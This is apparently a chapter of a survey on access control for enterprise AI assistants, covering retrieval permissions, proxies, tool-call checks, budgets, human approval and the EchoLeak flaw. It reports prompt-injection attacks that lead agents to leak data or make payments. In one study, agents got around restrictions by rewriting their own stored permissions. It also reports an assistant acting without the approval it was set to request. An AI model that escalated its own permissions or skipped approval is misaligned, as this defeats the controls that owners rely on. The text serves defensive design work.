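Sometimes people other than the user will read an assistant's answer. In a Microsoft position paper, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. Ordinary retrieval checks only whether Alice may read each document. They show that Bob's email can lead the assistant to look up a confidential figure and hide it in the reply as an innocent-looking detail, such as a meeting date. Alice then approves the reply. They propose checking the permissions of everyone who will read the reply before a document reaches the model, and asking Alice to consent to any exception.

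This rule would stop the disclosure, but when Ana writes to a supplier, the assistant could use little beyond that supplier's own invoices and earlier emails. She might have to approve exceptions so often that she stops reading the requests.

### Rows and columns in a database

Databases can set finer limits on what a query returns, by row and by column. A row rule, like those in Supabase's databases, might let an employee who queries the payroll table see only their own payslip. A column rule might show a manager people's job titles but not their salaries. The database can enforce both rules if the query arrives under the requester's identity.

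Even then, checking a model's choice against the requester's permissions may not be enough. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied a booking system that serves many hotels, where some users are allowed to see data from several of them. In the usual design, the model names a hotel in its tool call and the tool checks that the user has permission to see that hotel's data. In 26 trials, agents asked for data from a hotel outside their task. Each time, the tool correctly found that the user had permission for that hotel too, and supplied the data.

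The researchers then removed the hotel from the tool's arguments and took the user's permissions from a verified credential, so that no tool call could specify a different hotel. In 12 of 56 trials, the agents got around this by changing the stored permissions, which they had write access to. A user's permissions therefore have to be stored where the agent can't change them.

Row rules also have gaps. A rule on the bookings table doesn't protect a guest table that a query joins to it. In one such link, 15.72 per cent of rows led to another hotel's guest record, with names and contact details. An application may also reuse a database connection that still carries the previous user's permissions, much as one user's settings affected the next in Datadog's case study. Baig and colleagues opened a new connection for each request, which took 638 milliseconds over their network, about 21 times as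 long as a typical query. They now suggest reconsidering whether to reset the permissions on a reused connection instead, though a faulty reset would silently expose another hotel's data.

They also compared two places to enforce the rule. A module in the application can add it to each query, but any code that bypasses the module can read every hotel's data. If the database enforces the rule and the application has no permission to read the underlying tables, code that tries to read them directly gets an error.

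### Ana asks about invoices and payroll

Suppose Ana suspects that a colleague is billing the company through a side business. She asks the assistant which of last month's suppliers share a bank account with someone on the payroll. The model writes a query that matches invoices with payroll records by account number. Two suppliers match, but what Ana learns depends on how the database handles her request.

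| How the query runs | What the database returns | What the assistant is likely to tell Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Under the service account | Two names | Both names, which reveals payroll data |
| Under Ana's identity, with no permission for the payroll table | An error | That it cannot check payroll |
| Under Ana's identity, with a row rule that hides every payroll record | No matches | That no supplier shares an account with an employee, which is false |

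The third result discloses nothing, but it also gives the model no sign that the database hid the records, so an investigation that should continue could end. An explicit refusal is better here because everyone knows that the company has a payroll. In other cases, even a message that something is missing would reveal too much, such as the existence of a disciplinary file.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) calls this partial authorisation. The system can reject the whole question, answer the permitted part and explain what is missing, or ask the user to narrow the question. The assistant could list last month's suppliers and tell Ana that somebody else has to make the comparison. The payroll officer can't do it either, because she has no access to invoices. If the company wants this check, it can write a fixed program that compares the two tables and reports matches only to someone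 who may see both.

Ahmed used 21 invented questions to test an agent that checked permissions before running a query. It committed no violations, while an agent that ran every query directly committed seven. The second agent had no permission checks, so the test shows only that the checks worked as designed.

### A filter on both sides of each call

Many services can't apply rules this detailed, or receive only the agent's broad credential. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) put the rules in a proxy, a program that handles everything passing between the agent and the service. They call this Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. They work for Redpanda, a data company that sells such a system.

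The platform identifies the calling agent to the proxy, separately from anything the model writes. A component called a connector translates the call into an operation, a resource and the fields involved. The proxy then refuses the call, holds it for somebody's decision, or lets it continue. If the call continues, the proxy can narrow the query, limit the number of records or remove fields that the agent may not change. It sends the resulting call to the service with a credential that the agent never receives. Before the response enters the model's context, the proxy removes forbidden records, then removes forbidden fields, and finally masks text, such as passwords, that matches certain patterns.

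Two policies govern each call. The data owner's policy limits what any agent may do, and a second policy for the particular agent can only tighten that limit. At Ana's company, they might combine as follows.

| | Owner's policy | Assistant's policy | What the assistant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | All supplier invoices | This month's | This month's supplier invoices |
| Maximum per call | 500 | 100 | 100 |
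| Fields | Supplier, amount, date | Supplier, amount, bank account | Supplier, amount |

The assistant doesn't get the bank account, although its own policy includes it, because the owner never allowed it. If T stands for the set of exchanges that a policy allows, the rule is

T(owner's and agent's policies together) ⊆ T(owner's policy alone)

Millstone and colleagues prove this assuming that every call goes through the proxy, the agent's identity is genuine, and the connector describes the service correctly. A developer's mistake in the agent's policy therefore can't give the agent more access than the owner allowed, but the proof doesn't rule out the owner allowing too much.

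The connector may take considerable work to build, because the proxy can remove a field only if it knows where the field is. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output.

### What the proxy changed

The experiment used 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira, which tracks software projects, and ServiceNow, which manages requests to IT departments. It included 3,621 trials across several configurations and four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the main comparison, agents had the same six data-handling rules in their prompts and ran either with or without the proxy. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

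| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data in the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Much of the fall from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent comes from the definition of failure, which counts forbidden data that reaches the context even if the answer doesn't reveal it. Prompts can't keep data out of the context, but the proxy is designed to. When only exact values in the answer were counted, the rules in the prompt cut disclosures from 27.5 to 3.7 per cent, and the proxy cut them to 0.2. The stricter definition is still reasonable for a security test, because data in the context remains available to any later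 attack. The proxy also stopped every forbidden change, which no prompt did.

A completion counted as safe and useful if the agent finished the permitted work without a failure and without paraphrasing a protected fact. A language model judged part of this. Because some groups of similar tasks were larger than others, Millstone and colleagues weighted the groups equally in their main analysis. In that analysis, safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2), and failures fell by 41.2 points. With a second judge, the gain in safe and useful completion was 19.1 points.

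The drop in fulfilled tasks is harder to interpret. The policy required the proxy to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks, and the judge counted those as unfulfilled even though the proxy had acted correctly. Agents completed 71.7 per cent of the tasks in which the proxy was supposed to filter something. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, which is too few to show how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

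A further test on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, added the filters one group at a time. Controls on whole records prevented failure in only 46.7 per cent of trials. Removing fields raised this to 69.4 per cent, hiding further values and blocking forbidden changes raised it to 88.6 per cent, and masking patterns in the remaining text raised it to 100 per cent. A company that filters only by document or record would therefore still see many failures, at least on tasks like these. The perfect score depends on the secrets in the test having recognisable patterns, and the paper describes its masking of free text as only best-effort.

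### What permitted results give away

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that had never entered its context. The agent had inferred each address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. Removing more fields might have prevented this, but users often need the name.

Another agent learned about hidden addresses from the number of search results. The proxy removed the addresses from the response but still let the agent search by them, so the number of matching records showed which addresses contained a given piece of text. The automatic test recorded no failure, because no address appeared anywhere. Ana could work out a salary at her company in the same way if she could ask how many employees earn more than a certain amount and repeat the question with different amounts.

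A database that enforces column permissions normally refuses such a query, because using a column as a condition counts as reading it. A proxy that bans conditions on hidden fields has to distinguish the agent's conditions from those the policy adds, because its own row rules may depend on hidden fields. Millstone and colleagues also suggest returning less precise counts, setting a minimum group size and limiting related queries, but they tested none of these.

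Databases that search all the data and remove forbidden results afterwards can still leak what they hide. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026), Espiritu and Cash reconstructed hidden rows in PostgreSQL by measuring response times, and recovered approximate text from two widely used search systems by comparing ranking scores. Keeping a separate index for every combination of permissions avoids this because the search never touches the hidden data, but it takes up a great deal of storage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) proposes a compromise that groups vectors by who may read them and copies or merges groups to stay within a storage budget.

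### Knowledge in the model's weights

A model trained on payroll records may be able to repeat a salary without retrieving anything. This knowledge is spread across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no record for a filter to remove. A filter on the model's answers can look for salaries, but it can't determine whether a statement came from a document the user isn't allowed to read.

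Bhatt and colleagues instead apply an access rule to the whole model, so a company may give a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document in its training data. Finding a useful combination of documents and people is difficult because each extra document may exclude some users. If Ana's company trained one model on both invoices and payroll, neither Ana nor the payroll officer could use it. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data, uses a version of this approach, selecting a group of people and the documents that all of them may read.

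Other researchers have tried to teach one model to treat people differently according to their role. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two organisations with 20 roles each and compared three methods. They trained small classifiers to decide whether a role could make a request, trained larger language models to make the same decision, and trained the larger models to answer or refuse. Software added the user's role to each request.

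The most accurate models scored 90.0 per cent on one dataset and 89.3 per cent on the other, but they granted 18.9 and 25.2 per cent of forbidden requests, respectively. The models recognised nearly all roles from outside the organisation, but did much worse when a real employee asked for something that belonged to another role. In a separate test of requests with false claims of authority, accuracy was 70 per cent, rising to 87 per cent when the training included such claims. A payroll system that released a fifth of forbidden records would be unusable. The tests did not cover what happens when somebody changes jobs.

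Sun and colleagues propose Permit, a method that intervenes while the model generates its answer. They argue that access control governs whether information reaches a model but not what the model then does with it. Filters outside the model are therefore not enough, because retrieval, users and tools can all bring sensitive text into the context, and the model may also draw on what it learned in training.

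The method works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each stage of processing a text. Sun and colleagues compared these with and without a statement of the user's permissions. The differences were concentrated in a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. Permit adjusts a hidden state h only along such directions:

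h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z), where z = Rh and z′ = Wz + b

R extracts the few directions that matter for permissions. W and b, which Permit learns separately for each permission level, change the values along those directions. The formula then adds the change to the original state, and α sets its strength. If the change is too weak, restricted information gets through, and if it is too strong, it also suppresses information that the user is allowed to see.

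In tests on medical-system records with four roles and four permission levels, the better version of Permit leaked restricted information in 0.0 per cent of cases with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B. F1, which here measures how well the answers reproduced the permitted information, was 0.83 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. When users tried to talk Llama out of the rules, leakage was 1.0 per cent with Permit and 14.0 per cent with rules in the prompt.

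These results only partly support the argument. The restricted information was in the context, not the weights, and mostly in labelled fields that ordinary code could have removed before the model saw them. Permit would be more useful where permitted and forbidden facts share a paragraph, or where the model learned them in training, but the experiments did not test knowledge in the weights separately. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present the method as an addition to existing access control. The method also relies on other software to supply the user's permissions.

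Ana's company therefore has little reason to train the assistant on payroll. The payroll officer can get current figures from the database under her own identity, and if she changes jobs, the company can remove her permission before her next query. If a model had learned the salaries, the company would have to block her from using the model entirely.

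## Checking each action before it runs

Controls on what the assistant reads can't prevent every bad payment, because it has to read suppliers' invoices, and the text of one may lead the model to order a payment that nobody wanted. The company can still block that payment, because ordinary code runs after the model makes the tool call and before the money is sent.

### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

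Developers already decide which tools a model can call, so an assistant without a payroll tool can't issue a payroll call. But giving the model a tool allows every possible call to that tool. Ana's assistant needs the payment tool for her €1,200 invoice, and the same tool can pay €50,000. The tool's definition fixes the type of each argument, so software can reject an amount written as a word, but this check accepts both 1,200 and 50,000 because both are valid numbers.

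In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited specific versions of the public code for LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. LangChain and LlamaIndex are frameworks, libraries that run the loop between a model and its tools. The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limited which tools a model could use, but none had, by default, a deterministic check that examines a call's actual values before the tool runs and refuses when in doubt.

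LangChain's code looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model chose. Developers can add their own checks or a human approval step, so the finding applies to those who rely on the defaults. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more.

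To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried it out on a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checking program Mellafe Zuvic built, refused it because the account was not on the merchant's list. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the call in advance, so the test shows how the software handles a bad call but doesn't measure how often models make one. In a separate test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent for the 15 flagship models. A company that picks a cheap model for routine payments therefore needs the check more.

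### The steps of a check

ScopeGate refuses calls to any tool that its operator hasn't listed. For listed tools, it checks the arguments against lists of permitted values and the amount against a ceiling, and it requires an identifier so that repeated calls can be detected. It refuses any call that fails these checks or causes an error in the check itself. The lists must never come from a model's output, because text that corrupts the call could then corrupt the lists too. ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, but 48 attempts are too few to rule out that others would succeed.

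A full check of Ana's payment also has to establish who she is and which supplier she means.

| Step | What the code does | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the identity | Takes Ana's name from a verified credential | The service account's €100,000 limit applies |
| Resolve the real object | Finds the supplier's record and the bank account on file | The money goes to an account number printed on a forged invoice |
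| Test the arguments | Confirms that the supplier is verified and the amount is a positive number | A malformed amount gets past the limit |
| Apply the limits | Sets the amount aside from Ana's €5,000 for the day | Several small payments exceed the limit together |
| Detect repeats | Compares the payment's identifier with earlier ones | A retry pays the invoice twice |
| Deny by default | Refuses if a step fails or no rule covers the call | A new or misspelled operation runs unchecked |

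The supplier's record could change between the decision and the payment. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the target before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same target.

Testing an amount is harder than it looks. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results. Any comparison of size with NaN comes out false. A rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling therefore lets NaN through, because NaN is not above it. The corrected rule allows a call only if

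0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling

and the amount is finite. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, reports a similar mistake. An agent could give part of its budget to another agent, and the program accepted negative amounts, so giving away a negative sum increased the first agent's allowance. In both cases the developers had moved the limit into code and then made an error in the code.

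The check also needs the agent to submit its request as a structured call. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, if an agent just writes "please approve the Acme invoice", only another model can interpret the sentence, which makes the check uncertain again. A model may extract an amount from an email, but the code should compare it with the balance in the company's own records. In the essay's example, an agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, but anything above $10,000 also needs a person's approval. The code refuses a $1.2 million invoice without checking whether someone deceived the agent.

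Judging only the action, and not the reason for it, is an advantage because however an attacker disguises the reason for a $1.2 million payment, the amount is still over $50,000. But the planted instruction does matter when the payment it prompts is within the rules, so the essay goes too far in concluding that it never does. For example, only a narrower grant would stop the €4,000 payment that a stranger's email prompted.

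### Two payments and one limit

Suppose Ana has paid nothing today and asks the assistant to settle two invoices for €3,000 each. The assistant sends both payments at almost the same time. Each is below €5,000, but together they total €6,000.

| | Check first, record the payment later | Check and reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| First payment arrives | Finds €0 spent and passes | Reserves €3,000, leaving €2,000 |
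| Second arrives before the first has finished | Finds €0 spent and passes | Finds €2,000 left and is refused |
| Total paid | €6,000 | €3,000 |

ScopeGate's published ceiling would not prevent this, because it applies to each call separately. Ana's limit needs a record that all her payments share, and nothing may come between reading that record and changing it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the condition that such a record must always meet:

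reserved + committed ≤ B

B is the budget, "reserved" is the money set aside for payments in progress, and "committed" is the money already paid. The system makes a reservation only if the condition will still hold afterwards. When the payment goes through, the amount moves from reserved to committed, so their sum stays the same. The limit therefore holds no matter how many agents share the budget or what order their calls arrive in.

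An early check can still reject calls that obviously won't fit. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, combines a preflight check, which sets nothing aside, with a reservation, which records the most that an operation might use. If the operation certainly never started, the system releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. At Ana's company, a payment that timed out would reduce her allowance by €3,000, even if the money never left the account. She might have to postpone a legitimate payment, but she couldn't exceed her limit.

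*Concordat* avoids a shared record by dividing the budget. When one agent hands work to another, the software subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's, so they can't spend the same money. But one agent may run out while another holds money it doesn't need.

Retries need similar care, because a timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one operation and lets the service recognise a repeat. The key has to be linked to the reservation, so that a retry uses the €3,000 already set aside instead of reserving the same amount again.

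Choosing the key is harder. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the period in which it occurs. Under that scheme, two genuine orders with identical contents in the same period would look like one, and a retry in the next period would look like a new order. Zhou and Zhang point out that a conventional program retries the same request, but after a timeout an agent may make a new plan, split the payment in two or switch to another tool, so the contents no longer match. For invoices, the company could use the number in its own records as the key, since it stays the same whatever the agent does.

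A key works only if the receiving service checks it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test in which agents publish posts through a tool for four social networks, only one of which checks the key. Another can take three minutes to list a new post, so an agent that looks too soon may treat its first attempt as failed and post again. For services that don't support keys, *Verified Tool Calls* uses software to confirm that the earlier attempt had no effect before retrying. This still leaves a short interval in which two attempts can both succeed.

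### Where the check runs

ScopeGate can run inside the application, as a separate program on the same machine, or at a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the protection is the same in each place as long as every call with an outside effect goes through the check. In practice, the ways a call can bypass the check depend on where it runs.

| Where the check runs | What it can see | Which paths it misses |
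|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The tool calls that the framework runs, and usually the user's task | Other programs that hold the same credential, and whatever a tool's code does after it starts |
| Proxy between agent and services | The requests sent through it | Built-in tools and direct connections to a service |
| The service itself | Every request for its own data, including those from people and older programs | Actions at other services, and the user's task unless the request carries it |
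| Operating system | The files, processes and network connections of the programs it confines | The business meaning of a permitted connection, and what a remote service does with it |

Progent, a permission system from researchers at Berkeley and Santa Barbara, shows the trade-off between the first two rows. Developers can build it into an agent with a few lines of code, and it then covers the agent's built-in tools too. Users who can't change the agent can send its traffic through a proxy, but built-in tools bypass it. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, the proxy that filters records before they reach the model, also depends on every call passing through it.

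Tools that run code are the hardest case for a framework or proxy. A check can control whether the agent may start a program but, as the O'Reilly essay notes, not what the program then does. The operating system can confine the program by blocking its access to other files and networks. Zhou and Zhang mention AgentBound, which confines the programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, and ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests. Both cover paths that a framework may never observe, but someone has to translate a rule about purchases into rules about individual web requests.

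The payment service should enforce Ana's daily limit because every payment has to go through it. If the terms of her grant don't reach the service with her credential, the framework or a proxy has to apply them. If the assistant can run code, the company also needs the operating system to confine that code.

### Who decides what a task may do

The payment limit rarely changes, so an administrator can write it by hand. Rules for individual tasks are harder to write, because nobody can list in advance every supplier, folder and recipient that a clerk's requests might involve. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of permitted actions on two models, using 20 combinations of banking task and attack. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent on both models, because the gateway blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The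 gateway also blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it could not lower the attacks' success rate, because no attack had succeeded against either model even without it.

Users could grant the permissions themselves. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application arranges its resources as a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar. A permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When an agent issues a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A refuses the call unless the user has granted all of them. In a demonstration, an agent with permission to read June could neither read July nor add an event on 29 June. The same permission also limited an agent that used the calendar's web page, because AC4A covered up the parts of the page that the user hadn't granted access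 to.

AC4A can't yet express a condition such as a purchase below $200, except by defining cheap purchases as a separate resource, so Ana's limit would be awkward to express. Permissions last until someone removes them, and a permission to change one event also allows the agent to delete another on the same date. On web pages, anything that no rule covers stays visible, which is the opposite of denying by default. AC4A also depends on the application's function being correct. If the function reports that a call reads January when it reads into February, AC4A will let the agent see February.

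In other systems, a model drafts the rules for each task and ordinary code applies them. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, one such system built at Google. Conseca gives the drafting model only the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses, so text from a stranger's email never reaches the model. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the drafted rules might allow messages to company addresses with "urgent" in the subject and forbid deletions.

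In the Conseca experiment, an agent completed an average of 14.0 of 20 office tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes, because every task required a change. The researchers then planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested.

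That exception exposes one of the two limits that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. A drafter that never reads the emails can't tell which actions a task like "do what my manager's email asks" will require. The other limit is that a policy is only as good as the drafter's understanding of what the user wants. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the agent still reads everything. An agent controlled by planted text can look for a series of actions that the policy permits individually but that together cause harm.

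Progent lets the drafting model read what the agent finds, and uses code to limit the consequences. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write a policy as a list of rules about tools and their arguments. Prohibitions take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A model drafts the first policy from the user's request alone. As the agent works, the model may propose changes based on what the tools return. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then searches for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, then

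A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows and A(P′) is the set that the new policy allows. Progent applies such a change automatically, while any other change needs approval.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to pay one supplier's latest invoice. The first policy might allow payments to that supplier of up to €5,000. After the assistant reads the invoice, the model can narrow the policy to payments of up to €1,200 without asking anyone. If text in the invoice leads the model to add a second supplier, the solver detects the expansion. But the solver can't check whether a narrowing is sensible. If the first policy had allowed payments to any supplier, planted text could lead the model to narrow it to a supplier the attacker chose.

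### Progent on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the most common benchmark for this kind of defence. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases, in which the attacker's instructions appear in data that the agent reads.

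The benchmark uses code to check the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes, because a model used as a judge might be misled by the same planted text as the agent. It reports how many tasks the agent completes with no attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

With GPT-4o as the agent and no defence, attacks succeeded in 39.9 per cent of cases. A policy drafted at the start and never changed reduced this to 2.5 per cent. Allowing updates to the policy reduced it to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, no attack succeeded.

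Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0 per cent figure by approving every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the solver's ability to hold back an expansion didn't contribute to it. The figure shows that GPT-4o drafted good policies and that code applied them, even when attackers aimed their text at the drafting model. The zero depends on the researchers' assumption that the reviewer knows about security and rejects any malicious address. They also left out two attacks in the travel environment that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within what the task requires.

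Progent seems to need few approvals, since only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested Progent with handwritten policies. No attack succeeded, and agents completed 59.7 per cent of banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of workspace tasks while under attack. The competing system did about as well. Some of the failures may be tasks that the model would have failed anyway.

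AgentDojo probably understates how often such policies would keep agents from completing real work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. An agent told to pay a bill can predict at once that it will read a file and send money, so a policy drafted at the start usually fits. The paper's own benchmark requires new planning in every task, and outside text often contains instructions the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in before checkout. The average task offers 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Progent completed far fewer tasks on the new benchmark, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of drafting accurate rules for so many tools.

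The benchmark's standard attack has also become much less effective. Even with no defence, it never achieved its goal against the two models in the *aiAuthZ* test, both from 2026. A defence can hardly improve on that, so tests with this attack are now more useful for measuring a defence's drawbacks than for measuring what it prevents.

### Nobody has proved the checks correct

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let permissions differ between users, including AC4A, Conseca and Progent. Twelve use deterministic enforcement and eleven base their policies on a formal method, but none has a proof that its enforcement code is correct. For two of them, researchers formally analysed the design but not the program that runs. Progent's guarantee that permissions grow only with approval likewise holds only if the code implements the design. The NaN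 error in ScopeGate, a system outside the review, shows how a sensible rule can fail in the code that applies it. Michael and Roesner think a proof is worth attempting because enforcement code is a small part of an agent. Anderson similarly called for a monitor small enough to test completely.

Sharma and Grossman present AC4A as the component that enforces permissions, but the reviewers, Michael and Roesner, attribute the enforcement to the applications. They don't count this enforcement as deterministic, because the applications' functions might use a model. They add that the term "resource types" suggests a formal type system that the paper never defines. All four researchers work at the University of Washington, and the reviewers thank Grossman for feedback.

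The first objection is about what an application might do. The functions printed in the AC4A paper are ordinary code, and a company that writes its own in the same way will get the same answer every time. The objection about missing formality is more serious. Sharma and Grossman rightly define a sound check as one that never allows unauthorised access. They then write that the check stays sound as long as the function that subtracts permissions never returns resources beyond those the call needs. This condition isn't enough, because a function that always returned nothing would meet it, and an agent with permission to read June could then read every month. The function must also never drop a resource that the call needs and the user hasn't granted. An attempt at a proof would probably have revealed this missing condition.

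### When a person decides

A check can allow a call, refuse it, or hold it until a person with the authority to approve it decides. Ana can confirm that she wants a €1,200 payment, but she can't approve it if it exceeds her own limit.

The person also needs the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file's name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

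They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
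| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen put the original instruction first and stated, for example, that the attachment came from the full invoice records and would go to the auditor. After adjustment, this arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the effect is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Showing people more facts produced the larger gain. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than an office worker who sees a bad request once a month.

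The approval must apply to the call that runs, just as the finance director's approval has to name a supplier and an amount. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, software records the tool, file and recipient directly, without relying on the agent's description, and checks again if any of them changes after the review. In *Concordat*, a model can request approval, but only an application function can grant it.

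Some commercial products are less strict. Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, and it created one without asking. The browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but the only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it, so users had no way to ensure they would be asked every time.

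People who are asked to approve every action often stop reading the prompts. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often approval fails, since people don't file reports when a prompt prevents damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

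Narrower permissions can reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* also tested a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a defined area, such as one folder. Participants chose this limited option in 46.3 per cent of cases, 3.5 times as often as the unrestricted version in the ordinary system, and earlier choices settled 41.9 per cent of tool calls without a new prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another approach, in which software judges the risk of each action and asks only about the dangerous ones. The paper found no product that worked this way.

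Ana's company can get part of the benefit with a fixed rule. The payment service could approve payments within Ana's limit to suppliers it has paid before, and hold only the first payment to a new supplier. The legitimate payment that the gateway in *aiAuthZ* blocked would then have waited for a person's approval. That person would see the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account on a screen that doesn't appear often.

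## Controlling where data goes after a permitted read

A leak can consist of two actions that are each allowed. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to negotiate with a supplier of office chairs. The assistant looks up a rival supplier's prices, which Ana may read, and quotes them in an email to the first supplier, whom she may email. The database and the mail service each check her permissions correctly, but neither checks whether the rival's prices may go to that recipient. More generally, Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on.

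### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could cause such a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study named after the flaw, reports that one email from outside was enough. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only to use Copilot for ordinary work.

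Copilot had permission to read the confidential files because the employee did, but the system then trusted content and destinations it should not have. Copilot put the stranger's email into the same context as the company's own files and relied on a filter to detect hostile text. The program that displayed Copilot's answers then loaded outside content that an answer referred to, even though the stranger could influence the answer. A list of approved destinations should have stopped the data from leaving, but it included a Microsoft service that could forward requests elsewhere.

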